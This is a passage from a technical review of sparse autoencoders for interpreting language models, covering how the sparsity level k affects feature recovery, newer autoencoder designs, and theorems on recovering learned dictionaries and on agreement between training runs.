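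This agreement between the two measures is the best evidence that the toy results apply to language models, but it doesn't establish a true value of s. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the similarity measure is better at ruling out a clearly low k than at finding the best one. The similarity measure also assumes that true features are nearly perpendicular. If a model represents related features in similar directions, as with the days of the week, even a correct dictionary would have overlapping atoms.

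The correct k may also differ between atoms. At k = 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, most projections of the activation vectors onto the atoms were closer to zero than at k = 200, which suggests less mixing, but an unusual group of large projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that k was then too high for some atoms and still too low for others. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each atom, performed better at high k. In the toy model, its average number of active atoms also settled near the correct value of 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

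The right k also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 25 atoms for the 50 toy features, an autoencoder can at best learn the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are active on average. The cleanest atoms appeared near k = 7.6, although they still contained pieces of the features that had no atom.

A k of 200 makes the IHT conditions harder to meet. For Gemma-2-2B, where d is 2,304, any dictionary of 32,768 atoms has a δ₆₀₀ of at least 0.49, so none can meet Shen and Li's limit of 0.22 for k = s. Lowering k would make the condition possible to meet, but if s is about 200, it would also make training favor a dictionary that mixes the features.

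### A parent feature that disappears and returns

In tests on text embeddings, Peng and colleagues found a case where k seems to determine whether a feature has its own atom. They looked for atoms that detect the first letter of a word, in autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms. With 512 atoms and k = 32, one atom fired on at least 88% of the held-out words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms and the same k, the best atom for the letter "a" fired on every "ah" word but only 24% of "ab" words, 34% of "ap" words and 39% of "as" words. Separate atoms fired on the words in these three groups instead, and each contained part of the "a" direction. With 131,072 atoms and k = 128, a general "a" atom again fired on at least 93% of every group.

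The dip in detecting the parent feature was probably caused mainly by a small k, though the mid-sized dictionaries may also have had too few atoms to give the parent its own. k rose with dictionary size, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues retrained smaller autoencoders with k = 128. An atom that combines parent and child uses one nonzero entry in the code instead of two, which helps only when k is small. However, they retrained only three of the smaller sizes (512, 4,096 and 32,768), so the comparison could miss a dip between these sizes.

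With a high k, however, fewer atoms had a close match in every larger dictionary. For one of the two embedding models, the share of atoms in a 4,096-atom dictionary that had such matches fell from 73% when k was 32 to 59% when k was 128. For the other model, it fell from 69% to 64%. Peng and colleagues take this as support for the usual practice of raising k along with the number of atoms. That practice also fits the toy result for 25 atoms.

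They also varied k from 1 to 32 in simulations where every input had exactly eight active features. The choice of k mattered, but it didn't have to be exact. When k was far below eight, agreement between dictionaries of different sizes fell, more for firing patterns than for directions. These simulations used plain TopK, but because s was fixed, they don't test the harder case where sparsity varies between inputs.

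### Letting the number of atoms vary

The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* describes each type of encoder as a projection onto a set of allowed codes. An autoencoder works well only if that set suits the data. For plain TopK, the set contains codes with at most k active atoms, and k is the same for every input. Several newer designs relax this limit.

BatchTopK shares one budget across a batch, so the number of active atoms can vary between inputs. After training, it replaces the budget with a single threshold for all atoms, so the code for one input no longer depends on which others are in the batch. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes a Mutual Choice design that likewise shares its budget freely across tokens and features. The paper reports fewer dead atoms and better reconstruction at the same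 sparsity.

A shared budget still requires choosing an average k, and Wang (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, calls setting it properly "an unsolved problem". The autoencoders that mixed features in the toy models used BatchTopK, so letting k vary between inputs does not guarantee correct atoms.

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) object in *SoftSAE* that a threshold lets the number of atoms vary almost by accident, since several large outputs may reflect redundancy rather than distinct concepts. They add a small neural network that predicts a separate k̂ for each activation vector. Selecting the top k̂ outputs gives this network no useful gradient, so for most of training they use a smooth version that multiplies every output by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to k̂. They also penalize an average k̂ above a target. In the last phase, they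 freeze the predictor and switch to ordinary TopK, because otherwise the autoencoder can store information in outputs with tiny weights.

On CLIP, a vision model, the predictor gave low values to images of single objects on plain backgrounds and high values to cluttered scenes and images containing text. Blurring or cropping a complex image lowered k̂ more than covering parts of it with black rectangles, perhaps because the predictor treats sharp artificial edges as content. These tests suggest that k̂ follows visual complexity, but they don't show that it equals the number of true features, which nobody knows for these images.

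Stępień and colleagues also compared autoencoder designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 atoms. The middle columns of the table show a measure of absorption, which occurs when a parent feature's atom fails to fire because a child feature's atom has taken over its role. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries, so the first atoms must also reconstruct the input without the rest.

| Design | Absorption, k = 20 | Absorption, k = 40 | Absorption, k = 80 | Variance explained, k = 80 |
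|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.255 | 0.275 | 0.159 | 0.882 |
| BatchTopK | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.116 | 0.882 |
| SoftSAE | 0.299 | 0.226 | 0.093 | 0.874 |
| Matryoshka | 0.105 | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.869 |

At k = 40 and k = 80, SoftSAE has less absorption than TopK and BatchTopK, but slightly worse reconstruction. However, raising k from 20 to 80 reduces absorption more than switching from TopK to SoftSAE does at any of these values of k. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that parent features disappear when k is too small. SoftSAE also took about six hours to train, compared with 2.5 for the other designs.

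The number of atoms could also be set by a measure of the text's complexity, which a linear probe can estimate from x. The autoencoder then keeps more atoms for more complex inputs. This removes the need to learn k̂ from reconstruction error, but the result depends on how complexity is measured, because a difficult sentence need not have more active features than an easy one.

In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues instead train one autoencoder to reconstruct well at several values of k at once, so that the user can choose k afterwards without retraining. They call this HierarchicalTopK. The argument about mixing still applies. At values of k below s, the loss falls when atoms tilt away from the true features, while at higher values a small tilt barely raises it. Under the assumptions of the theorem in *Sparse but Wrong*, the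 true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the combined loss, even if one of the values of k is correct.

### Penalties before the selection

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, keep k fixed for every input but add a penalty on the encoder outputs before TopK selection. They tried two penalties separately. One is the sum of the positive outputs outside the top k, which the reconstruction loss ignores in an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The other is the sum of all positive outputs divided by their Euclidean norm. For m equal positive outputs this ratio is √m, so reducing it concentrates the code on fewer atoms without shrinking it overall. Both penalties apply only to atoms that are selected for at least one input in the batch. Without this restriction, far more atoms died in most of the settings they tried.

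The tests used autoencoders with 8,192 atoms on three vision models. The main measure, monosemanticity, is the average similarity between the images that activate an atom. The penalty on unselected outputs raised monosemanticity in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k, with almost no change in reconstruction. For one model at k = 32, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.47. The ratio penalty usually raised it by less.

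The penalties also made the autoencoders less sensitive to the k used after training. An ordinary TopK autoencoder reconstructs worse if the user keeps more atoms than it trained with, because the extra outputs were never trained to be useful. With either penalty, the error barely rose when the user kept more atoms. With the ratio penalty, it was also lower than the ordinary autoencoder's when the user kept fewer. Overestimating k after training therefore does little harm to reconstruction, as with noiseless IHT, although IHT corrects the extra coefficients step by step, while the penalties make the extra outputs small during training.

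None of this shows that the atoms are closer to the true features. An atom that mixes two features that usually occur together, such as cows and grass, would also respond to similar-looking images, so it could score high on monosemanticity. The monosemanticity of ordinary TopK autoencoders fell as k rose from 32 to 128 on every model and dataset, which on its own would favour a small k, but the higher scores don't rule out the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at low k.

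None of these designs appears to have a recovery guarantee. Stępień and colleagues relate k̂ to the local dimension of the data, but they don't prove that their predictor finds this dimension or that training finds the true atoms. Jacquier and colleagues support their penalties only with experiments.

### Stopping rules need a fixed dictionary

Adaptive pursuit methods such as graded Hard Thresholding Pursuit also let the number of atoms vary, and they have guarantees. They can stop once the residual is small only because the dictionary D generated x and satisfies a condition on δ_r.

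With a mixed dictionary, the same rule can miscount. The rotated atom d₁ from the two-feature example and d₂ = f₂ form such a dictionary. Suppose orthogonal matching pursuit adds atoms until less than 10% of the squared length of x is unexplained. For x = f₁ + f₂, d₁ alone leaves 5% unexplained, so the method stops at one atom although two features are active. For x = f₁, d₁ leaves 28%, so the method adds d₂ and returns x = 1.18d₁ − 0.62d₂. This code uses two atoms for one active feature, and d₂ represents the inactive feature f₂. Both codes meet the stopping rule, and the second has no error.

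Applying such a rule during training might not fix this. Early on, the atoms fit the data poorly, so the residual is large and the rule would keep adding atoms, allowing dense codes. If atoms later start to mix features, common combinations of features need fewer atoms, the rule stops sooner, and the shorter codes reinforce the mixing. The residual only measures how well the current dictionary fits, so we can't use it to tell whether a code is short because few features are present or because the atoms are mixed.

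Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe an autoencoder that uses a stopping rule. It adds atoms to each code until the code's length roughly matches that of x. The rule assumes a small δ_r, which the learned dictionary may not have, and it seems to keep many more atoms than people usually consider practical.

After training, a pursuit method can treat a learned dictionary as the true one. Peng and colleagues did this to examine an atom from a 4,096-atom autoencoder that fired on several unrelated uses of "transform", including the Transformers films and electrical transformers. They used the 131,072 atoms of their largest dictionary as a stand-in for the true atoms and ran orthogonal matching pursuit until the squared error was at most 0.05. It stopped after 17 atoms, and the five with the largest positive coefficients each had a clearer meaning than the original. The count of 17 depends on the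 tolerance and on the larger dictionary.

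## What can be proved when the dictionary is learned as well?

The IHT proof shows that every iteration reduces the distance between the current code and the true code z*. This argument relies on z* and the dictionary staying fixed. When training also changes the dictionary, the code that best explains x changes too, so getting closer to the previous best code doesn't guarantee getting closer to the new one.

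The proof covers one half of such training, computing the codes, because errors in the atoms act as noise. Let D* be the true dictionary, D the current one and z* the true code. Then the noise is e = (D* − D)z*, and if D satisfies the RIP condition, IHT on D returns a code within 4‖e‖ of z*. A complete argument must also show that updating the atoms with these slightly wrong codes moves them closer to D*, which the IHT theorems do not cover.

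The best dictionary is also not unique, because swapping two atoms along with their coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Averaging two orderings that differ by one swap merges the swapped atoms into one direction, which usually reconstructs worse. The loss is therefore not convex, and training can stop at a dictionary that is wrong under every ordering. This seems to have happened to the autoencoder that started at k = 2 and kept its mixed atoms after k reached the correct 11. Proofs about learned dictionaries either assume that training starts near one ordering of D* or ignore the path of training and describe what a good final dictionary must look like.

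### When the data allow only one dictionary

Even a perfect training method can recover D* only if the data determine it. Suppose that s = 2 and there is no noise. Inputs that combine atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, inputs that combine atoms 1 and 3 lie in another, and the two planes meet in the line through atom 1. Now suppose a second dictionary also represents every input exactly with k = 2. Its pairs of atoms span only finitely many planes. If the inputs fill the first plane, one of these must be that plane, because any other plane meets it in at most a line, and finitely many lines cannot fill a plane. The same holds for the plane of atoms 1 and 3. If every four atoms of the second dictionary are linearly independent, two of its planes can meet in a line only if they share an atom, so it must contain atom 1, up to sign.

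Peng and colleagues report that Hillar and Sommer (2015) and others proved the true dictionary unique among dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same sparsity. Peng and colleagues extend this to dictionaries of other sizes. Suppose the true dictionary D* has n atoms, with at most s active per input, and another dictionary with m atoms, at most k active, reproduces every input exactly with nonnegative coefficients. Suppose both also satisfy the earlier condition ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖, which ensures that different sparse codes produce different inputs. Then k must be at least s, and m must be at least n unless k is at least 2s. If m = n and k = s, the other dictionary is D* with its atoms reordered.

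The proof connects each true atom to the rival atoms that reconstruct it. Peng and colleagues show that when k is below 2s, every set of true atoms connects to at least as many rival atoms. Hall's theorem, a standard result about matchings, then implies that each true atom can be paired with a different rival atom, so the rival dictionary has at least n atoms. To illustrate what favours the true atoms, they describe someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person needs a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", and so uses two words where "tree" would do.

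However, the theorem does not cover a user who has enough atoms but sets k too high, and the dictionary may not be unique in that case. Suppose every input contains exactly one of two perpendicular features f₁ and f₂, so s = 1. The atoms f₁ and (f₂ − ½f₁)/1.118 from the previous section reproduce every input exactly with k = 2. IHT with k = 2 and the true dictionary would still find the true codes, but if the dictionary is learned with k = 2, no amount of data would favor the true dictionary over these atoms.

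The theorem also requires the possible inputs to include every combination of s features, with coefficients varied enough to fill the space those features span. For n = 4,096 and s = 40, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, most of which would not correspond to any sensible text.

### IHT inside dictionary learning

Uniqueness does not provide a method for finding D*. *NOODL* (Rambhatla, Li and Haupt, 2019) provides the closest result to an IHT guarantee for a learned dictionary. Its algorithm alternates between estimating codes and updating atoms.

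To estimate the codes for a new batch of inputs, the algorithm computes Dᵀx and sets to zero every entry smaller in absolute value than C/2, where C is a known lower bound on the size of the nonzero coefficients. It then repeats

z ← T_τ(z + η·Dᵀ(x − Dz)),

where η is a step size and T_τ sets to zero the entries smaller than τ in absolute value. This is IHT with a fixed threshold in place of a fixed k.

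To update the atoms, it averages over the batch:

D ← D + η_D · average of (x − Dz)·sign(z)ᵀ,

and rescales every atom to length one. It then draws a fresh batch and starts again.

The error argument first establishes that the support is recovered. Each entry of Dᵀx is the true coefficient, which is zero for an inactive atom, plus interference from the active atoms. If every current atom is close to its true atom and s is small, the interference stays below C/2 with high probability, so the first pass selects exactly the right atoms with the right signs. Rambhatla and colleagues then choose η and τ so that later steps preserve this support.

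Once the support is settled, the coefficient error has two parts. The first is left over from the first pass, and each step shrinks it to at most 1 − η(1 − μ − 2ε) times its previous size, where μ is the coherence of D* and ε is the largest distance between a current atom and its true atom. The second comes from errors in the atoms and is at most of order √(sε). After enough steps, the first part is negligible.

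To see why the atoms improve, consider the inputs on which atom j is active. The proof assumes that the nonzero coefficients have mean zero and are pairwise independent. If we multiply x by the sign of zⱼ and average, the contributions of the other atoms cancel, leaving c·dⱼ*, where c is the average size of zⱼ. The same average of the reconstruction Dz is close to c·dⱼ. The update therefore moves dⱼ in roughly the direction dⱼ* − dⱼ, straight towards the true atom. Rambhatla and colleagues prove that after t rounds

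‖dⱼ − dⱼ*‖² ≤ (1 − ω)ᵗ × (the initial squared distance)

for some ω between 0 and ½. Better atoms give better codes in the next round, and both errors go to zero.

The IHT steps are essential to this result. Rambhatla and colleagues report that a 2015 algorithm by Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra, which estimates the codes in a single thresholded pass, leaves an error of up to order √(s/d) in its atoms. That would be 0.23 for s = 40 and d = 768 if the constant were one. Even if every atom is already correct, a single pass adds ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩zⱼ to the coefficient of each other active atom i. Multiplying by the sign of zⱼ and averaging doesn't cancel this term, so the update pushes dⱼ away from the atoms that it overlaps and is active with. A TopK encoder also makes a single pass, so this could distort its learned atoms in the same way, although learned encoder rows may reduce the effect.

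In tests with d = 1,000 and n = 1,500, NOODL recovered the atoms and codes for s between 10 and 100, while two versions of the 2015 algorithm stopped improving with a clearly visible error for s = 10, 20 and 50. The theory covers s only up to roughly √d, which is well below 100.

### What the NOODL proof needs

The most demanding condition is that every initial atom must be within a small constant times 1/log d of its true atom. For d = 768, even a constant of one would require a cosine similarity of about 0.99. If an autoencoder starts with 4,096 random atoms, the closest one to a given true atom typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.13. Rambhatla and colleagues suggest a separate initialization algorithm, and also saw NOODL converge from outside the required region.

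The sparsity s can be at most of order 1/(μ·log d), where μ is the dictionary's coherence. With d = 768, n = 4,096 atoms, the lowest coherence the Welch bound allows and a constant of one, the limit is four active atoms. The number of atoms must also stay within a constant multiple of d, and each round needs about n·s² fresh inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. For s = 40, that is 6.6 million, though a small experiment succeeded with about one input per atom.

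The supports must also be random, with all atoms about equally common and pairs of atoms firing together about as often as they would by chance. But features of text have very unequal frequencies, and many are correlated. The coefficients must have mean zero, which excludes the nonnegative codes of a TopK autoencoder. With nonnegative codes, the other atoms' contributions no longer cancel in the average, so their errors affect the update for atom j.

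IHT's tolerance for a large k does not carry over to NOODL. It needs C rather than s to set its first threshold, but its proof depends on selecting exactly the true support in every round. If we replaced the threshold with H_k and set k above s, the code would usually contain false atoms. With a fixed, correct dictionary, their coefficients would shrink towards zero. But NOODL's atom update uses only the sign of each coefficient, so a false atom with a coefficient of 0.001 moves as much as a true atom with the same residual.

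Other algorithms relax some of these conditions but have other limitations. According to Rambhatla and colleagues, a 2015 algorithm by Barak, Kelner and Steurer allows s to grow almost in proportion to n but may take exponential time. Chatterji and Bartlett (2017) start from random atoms, but their result holds only in very high dimensions. A 2012 method by Spielman, Wang and Wright needs no special starting point but applies only to dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, which excludes the autoencoders discussed here.

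### Gradient descent on an autoencoder

Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, come closer to actual autoencoder training. Their autoencoder uses the same matrix as encoder and decoder, encodes each input in one pass, and learns by gradient descent on the reconstruction loss, with a slightly simplified gradient. They prove that if data is unlimited and the initial dictionary is within a small constant times 1/log d of D*, training converges to a small neighbourhood of D*.

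One version of the theorem covers nonnegative codes and an encoder that keeps every output above half the smallest true coefficient. Its proof also covers TopK when every input has exactly s active features and k = s. With high probability, the outputs at active positions exceed half the smallest coefficient and all others stay below a quarter of it. TopK then keeps the same outputs as the threshold, so both autoencoders compute the same codes and updates. If k is larger than s, TopK can also keep outputs at inactive positions, of up to a quarter of the smallest coefficient, and the proof no longer applies.

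The conditions here are about as strict as NOODL's. The coherence must be at most δ/s, where δ is the initial error of the atoms. With δ = 1/log d, d = 768 and n = 4,096, this again allows at most four active atoms, even if the coherence is as low as the Welch bound.

A small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows why the starting point matters. Each input was one of ten atoms in 784 dimensions plus a little noise. Gradient descent reached a low reconstruction loss from all three starting points they tried: near the true atoms, at the principal components of the data, and at random. But it did not find the true atoms from the principal components or the random start. Ten other directions that span nearly the same space can reconstruct such data well if the encoder can use several of them at once. A low loss therefore does not show that the true atoms were recovered, even when each input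 contains only one.

For ReLU autoencoders, *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) proves that the expected gradient becomes negligible throughout a small neighbourhood of D* as the number of atoms grows. D* is therefore approximately a stationary point, and the paper's experiments suggest that it is a local minimum. But this does not show that training moves towards D* within that neighbourhood. For TopK with k below s, the theorem in *Sparse but Wrong* shows that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum.

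### Controlling how often each atom fires

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove recovery for a different training method. Each atom has a bias that shifts its encoder output, and the user sets a target for how often atoms should fire. The algorithm lowers the bias of an atom that fires too often and raises the bias of one that almost never fires. Gradient descent adjusts the atoms.

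They prove that this method recovers every feature with high probability if the target frequency p falls in a suitable range. Let f be the fraction of inputs that contain a given feature. For large s and ignoring logarithms, the condition is roughly

f ≤ p ≤ min(√f, d·f).

If d is at least 100, the theorem therefore allows an atom to fire on up to one input in 100 when its feature occurs in only one in 10,000. Like the IHT theorems for a known dictionary, it lets the user overestimate how much is active, but not underestimate it by much. It is the only theorem here that proves such a tolerance when the dictionary is learned as well.

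The theorem requires a very wide autoencoder instead of a starting point near the true dictionary. The number of learned atoms must be at least of order n·p⁻ˢ, where n is the number of true features. At the largest p that the theorem allows, this is about n to the power (s + 3)/2 when s is at least 3. For 10,000 features with three active at a time, that is 10¹² atoms, and for s = 50 the exponent is 26.5. The theorem also assumes random Gaussian atoms, a constant s and, in its simplest form, equal coefficients. It does not apply to TopK, which sets the number of active atoms per input but not how often each atom fires.

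In practice, far fewer atoms can be enough. Chen and colleagues generated data from 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of the inputs had three active features, and the other half had 20. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 atoms and counted a feature as recovered if any atom was similar enough to it. Their full method divides the atoms into groups with different target frequencies.

| Cosine similarity required | Adapted biases, wide range of frequencies | Adapted biases, badly chosen range | TopK, k = 20 | TopK, k = 30 | TopK, k = 50 |
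|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.8 | 100% | 38.3% | 100% | 98.4% | 94.5% |
| at least 0.9 | 100% | 3.9% | 98.4% | 24.2% | 23.4% |

TopK did well when k equalled the largest number of active features in any input, even though k then exceeded the number of active features by 17 for half of the inputs. Raising k above that maximum made most atoms less accurate but seldom lost a feature altogether. With 64 atoms per feature, however, each feature has many chances to be matched, and the test doesn't penalize atoms that match no feature.

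### Dictionaries that are too small

A language model may represent far more features than any autoencoder has atoms. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that a good dictionary still contains the most common true atoms. Rank the features by pᵢ, the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions for all features ranked below the m-th. For any chosen level of accuracy, there is a constant C such that a good dictionary with m atoms recovers the direction and firing pattern of every feature with

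pᵢ ≥ C·T(m).

If the frequencies fall as 1/i², then T(m) is proportional to 1/m, and the theorem guarantees recovery of about the √m most common features, which is 64 features for m = 4,096 and a constant of one. If the frequencies fall only as 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do, the tail is so heavy that the theorem guarantees almost nothing unless m is close to the full number of features. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

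Peng and colleagues first show that if the learned dictionary approximates all combinations of some s true atoms well, then s of its own atoms must span nearly the same subspace as those true atoms. As before, they then intersect such subspaces to isolate individual atoms.

"Good" means that the loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for m atoms with k = s. The theorem assumes such a loss and does not prove that training achieves it. It would apply to a TopK autoencoder that reached this loss, but a one-pass encoder may be unable to. As m approaches the true number of features, the lowest possible loss goes to zero, while interference keeps the encoder's loss above zero. For simplicity, the theorem also assumes that every input has exactly s active features. The learned dictionary must keep all 2s-sparse codes apart.

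A third theorem covers parent and child features, for which the directions are no longer unique. If the child c fires only when the parent p does, then for any λ ≥ 0

z_p·p + z_c·c = (z_p + λz_c)·p + z_c·(c − λp).

The right-hand side uses a different atom for the child, but both atoms fire on the same inputs as before. The theorem therefore guarantees only the firing patterns.

If the theory is right, common features should appear in dictionaries of every size. Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms on vectors from two embedding models, using 90 million texts. They matched atoms one to one across dictionaries, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6% of atoms for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared firing patterns instead, requiring a correlation of at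 least 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theorem predicts.

These results support the idea that larger dictionaries keep old features while adding rarer ones. But 70% of 4,096 atoms is nearly 2,900, far more than the theorem guarantees under plausible frequencies, so the proof does not explain most of the agreement. Agreement was lower between the two embedding models, with about 11,000 of the 131,072 features in their largest dictionaries having matching firing patterns at the same threshold.

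### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Two encoders with the same dictionary can still activate different atoms for the same input. For example, suppose the dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and k = 2. The input (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also about 0.745 times the sum of the last two. With this dictionary, the two encoders could reconstruct every input equally well while using entirely different atoms.

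Nelson and colleagues construct such a dictionary for every k of at least 2 and prove that, for any k-sparse encoder used with it, another encoder gives identical reconstructions but different supports on some inputs. They state this for continuous encoders, which excludes TopK because its outputs jump when the selection changes, but the construction doesn't depend on continuity. All the atoms in their dictionary lie in a space of only k dimensions, where sparse codes are highly ambiguous. The theorem therefore shows that a stable dictionary doesn't always determine the supports, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries have this problem.

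A second theorem gives conditions under which two training runs must nearly agree on both atoms and codes. Both dictionaries must satisfy the approximate RIP, and both runs must have a small reconstruction error on almost every input. For every atom, there must be two supports that share that atom and no other. Finally, each code must use the least-squares coefficients for its support. A single TopK pass generally doesn't produce these coefficients, but refitting them after training would.

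The proof matches each support in one run to a support in the other that spans nearly the same subspace. If two supports in the first run share only atom i, their matches in the second run must also share exactly one atom, which is the counterpart of atom i. Since the theorem compares two runs, it needs no true dictionary or true s. It also cannot show that the shared atoms are the ones the language model uses.

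The permitted reconstruction error is very small. Its length can be at most

ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k·(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²),

where δ is the approximate RIP constant and ζ measures how varied the codes on a single support are. For inputs of length one, ζ cannot be much above 1 when δ = 0, its best value. With k = 40, the limit is then about 0.007. The TopK autoencoder for Pythia-160M has a typical error of 0.41. Even the five-step autoencoder that almost perfectly reconstructs artificial data has an error of about 0.03.

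The proof guarantees a far smaller ζ. While formalizing the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak. The codes on one support in the first run must remain varied even among inputs that also share a support in the second run. Their corrected proof allows for every possible second support, which makes the guaranteed ζ smaller than 10⁻³⁸⁰⁰ for n = 4,096 and k = 40. The theorem is best read as a statement that, in the limit, two runs agree more closely as their reconstruction errors go to zero with everything else fixed.

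The corrected assumption also rules out k > s for noiseless data, because it requires the codes on each support to fill some region of k-dimensional space. If only s features generated x, then x lies in one of finitely many s-dimensional subspaces. If the encoder computes the coefficients linearly on each support, its codes for these inputs cannot fill a k-dimensional region when k > s.

None of the convergence or agreement theorems applies as it stands to an ordinary TopK autoencoder trained from a random start with an overestimated k.

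| Theorem | Does it cover TopK training? | Is a low loss proved or assumed? | Must k match s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambhatla and colleagues | no, it uses IHT with a threshold | proved, from a close start | no k, but the support must be exact |
| Nguyen and colleagues | only with shared weights and a close start | proved, up to a small error | yes, on every input |
| Chen and colleagues | no, it adapts biases | recovery proved directly | no k, and atoms may fire too often |
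| Peng and colleagues, small dictionaries | only if training reaches a near-optimal loss | assumed | yes |
| Nelson and colleagues, agreement between runs | only with refitted coefficients | assumed | k cannot exceed s without noise |

### How far separate runs agree

Researchers disagree about how stable TopK autoencoders are in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features. Nelson and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2025), who argue that TopK dictionaries are fairly stable when one matches their atoms by cosine similarity.

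Nelson and colleagues' measurements are consistent with both views. For TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, but for a typical input two runs shared only about 27 of their 40 active atoms. Both figures were lower on Pythia-160M.

Some of this disagreement may come from the features themselves. In a variant of their artificial data, Nelson and colleagues drew the true atoms in clusters, so some were similar to one another. Runs of the five-step autoencoder then shared about 37 of their 40 active atoms, compared with nearly all 40 when the true atoms were independent. Runs of plain TopK shared about ten, but TopK also lacked the atoms it needed to represent the signed coefficients in these data.

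Chen and colleagues used a stricter test on larger dictionaries of about 66,000 atoms, trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compared six runs in pairs and counted the atoms in one run that had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some atom in the other. For TopK, only 0.32% did, or roughly 210 atoms. Their method raised this to 0.37%, and autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients were more consistent than either by most of the paper's measures. Nearly all of the matched TopK atoms were among the 10% with the largest maximum activations, so strongly responding atoms are much more likely to reappear in another run.
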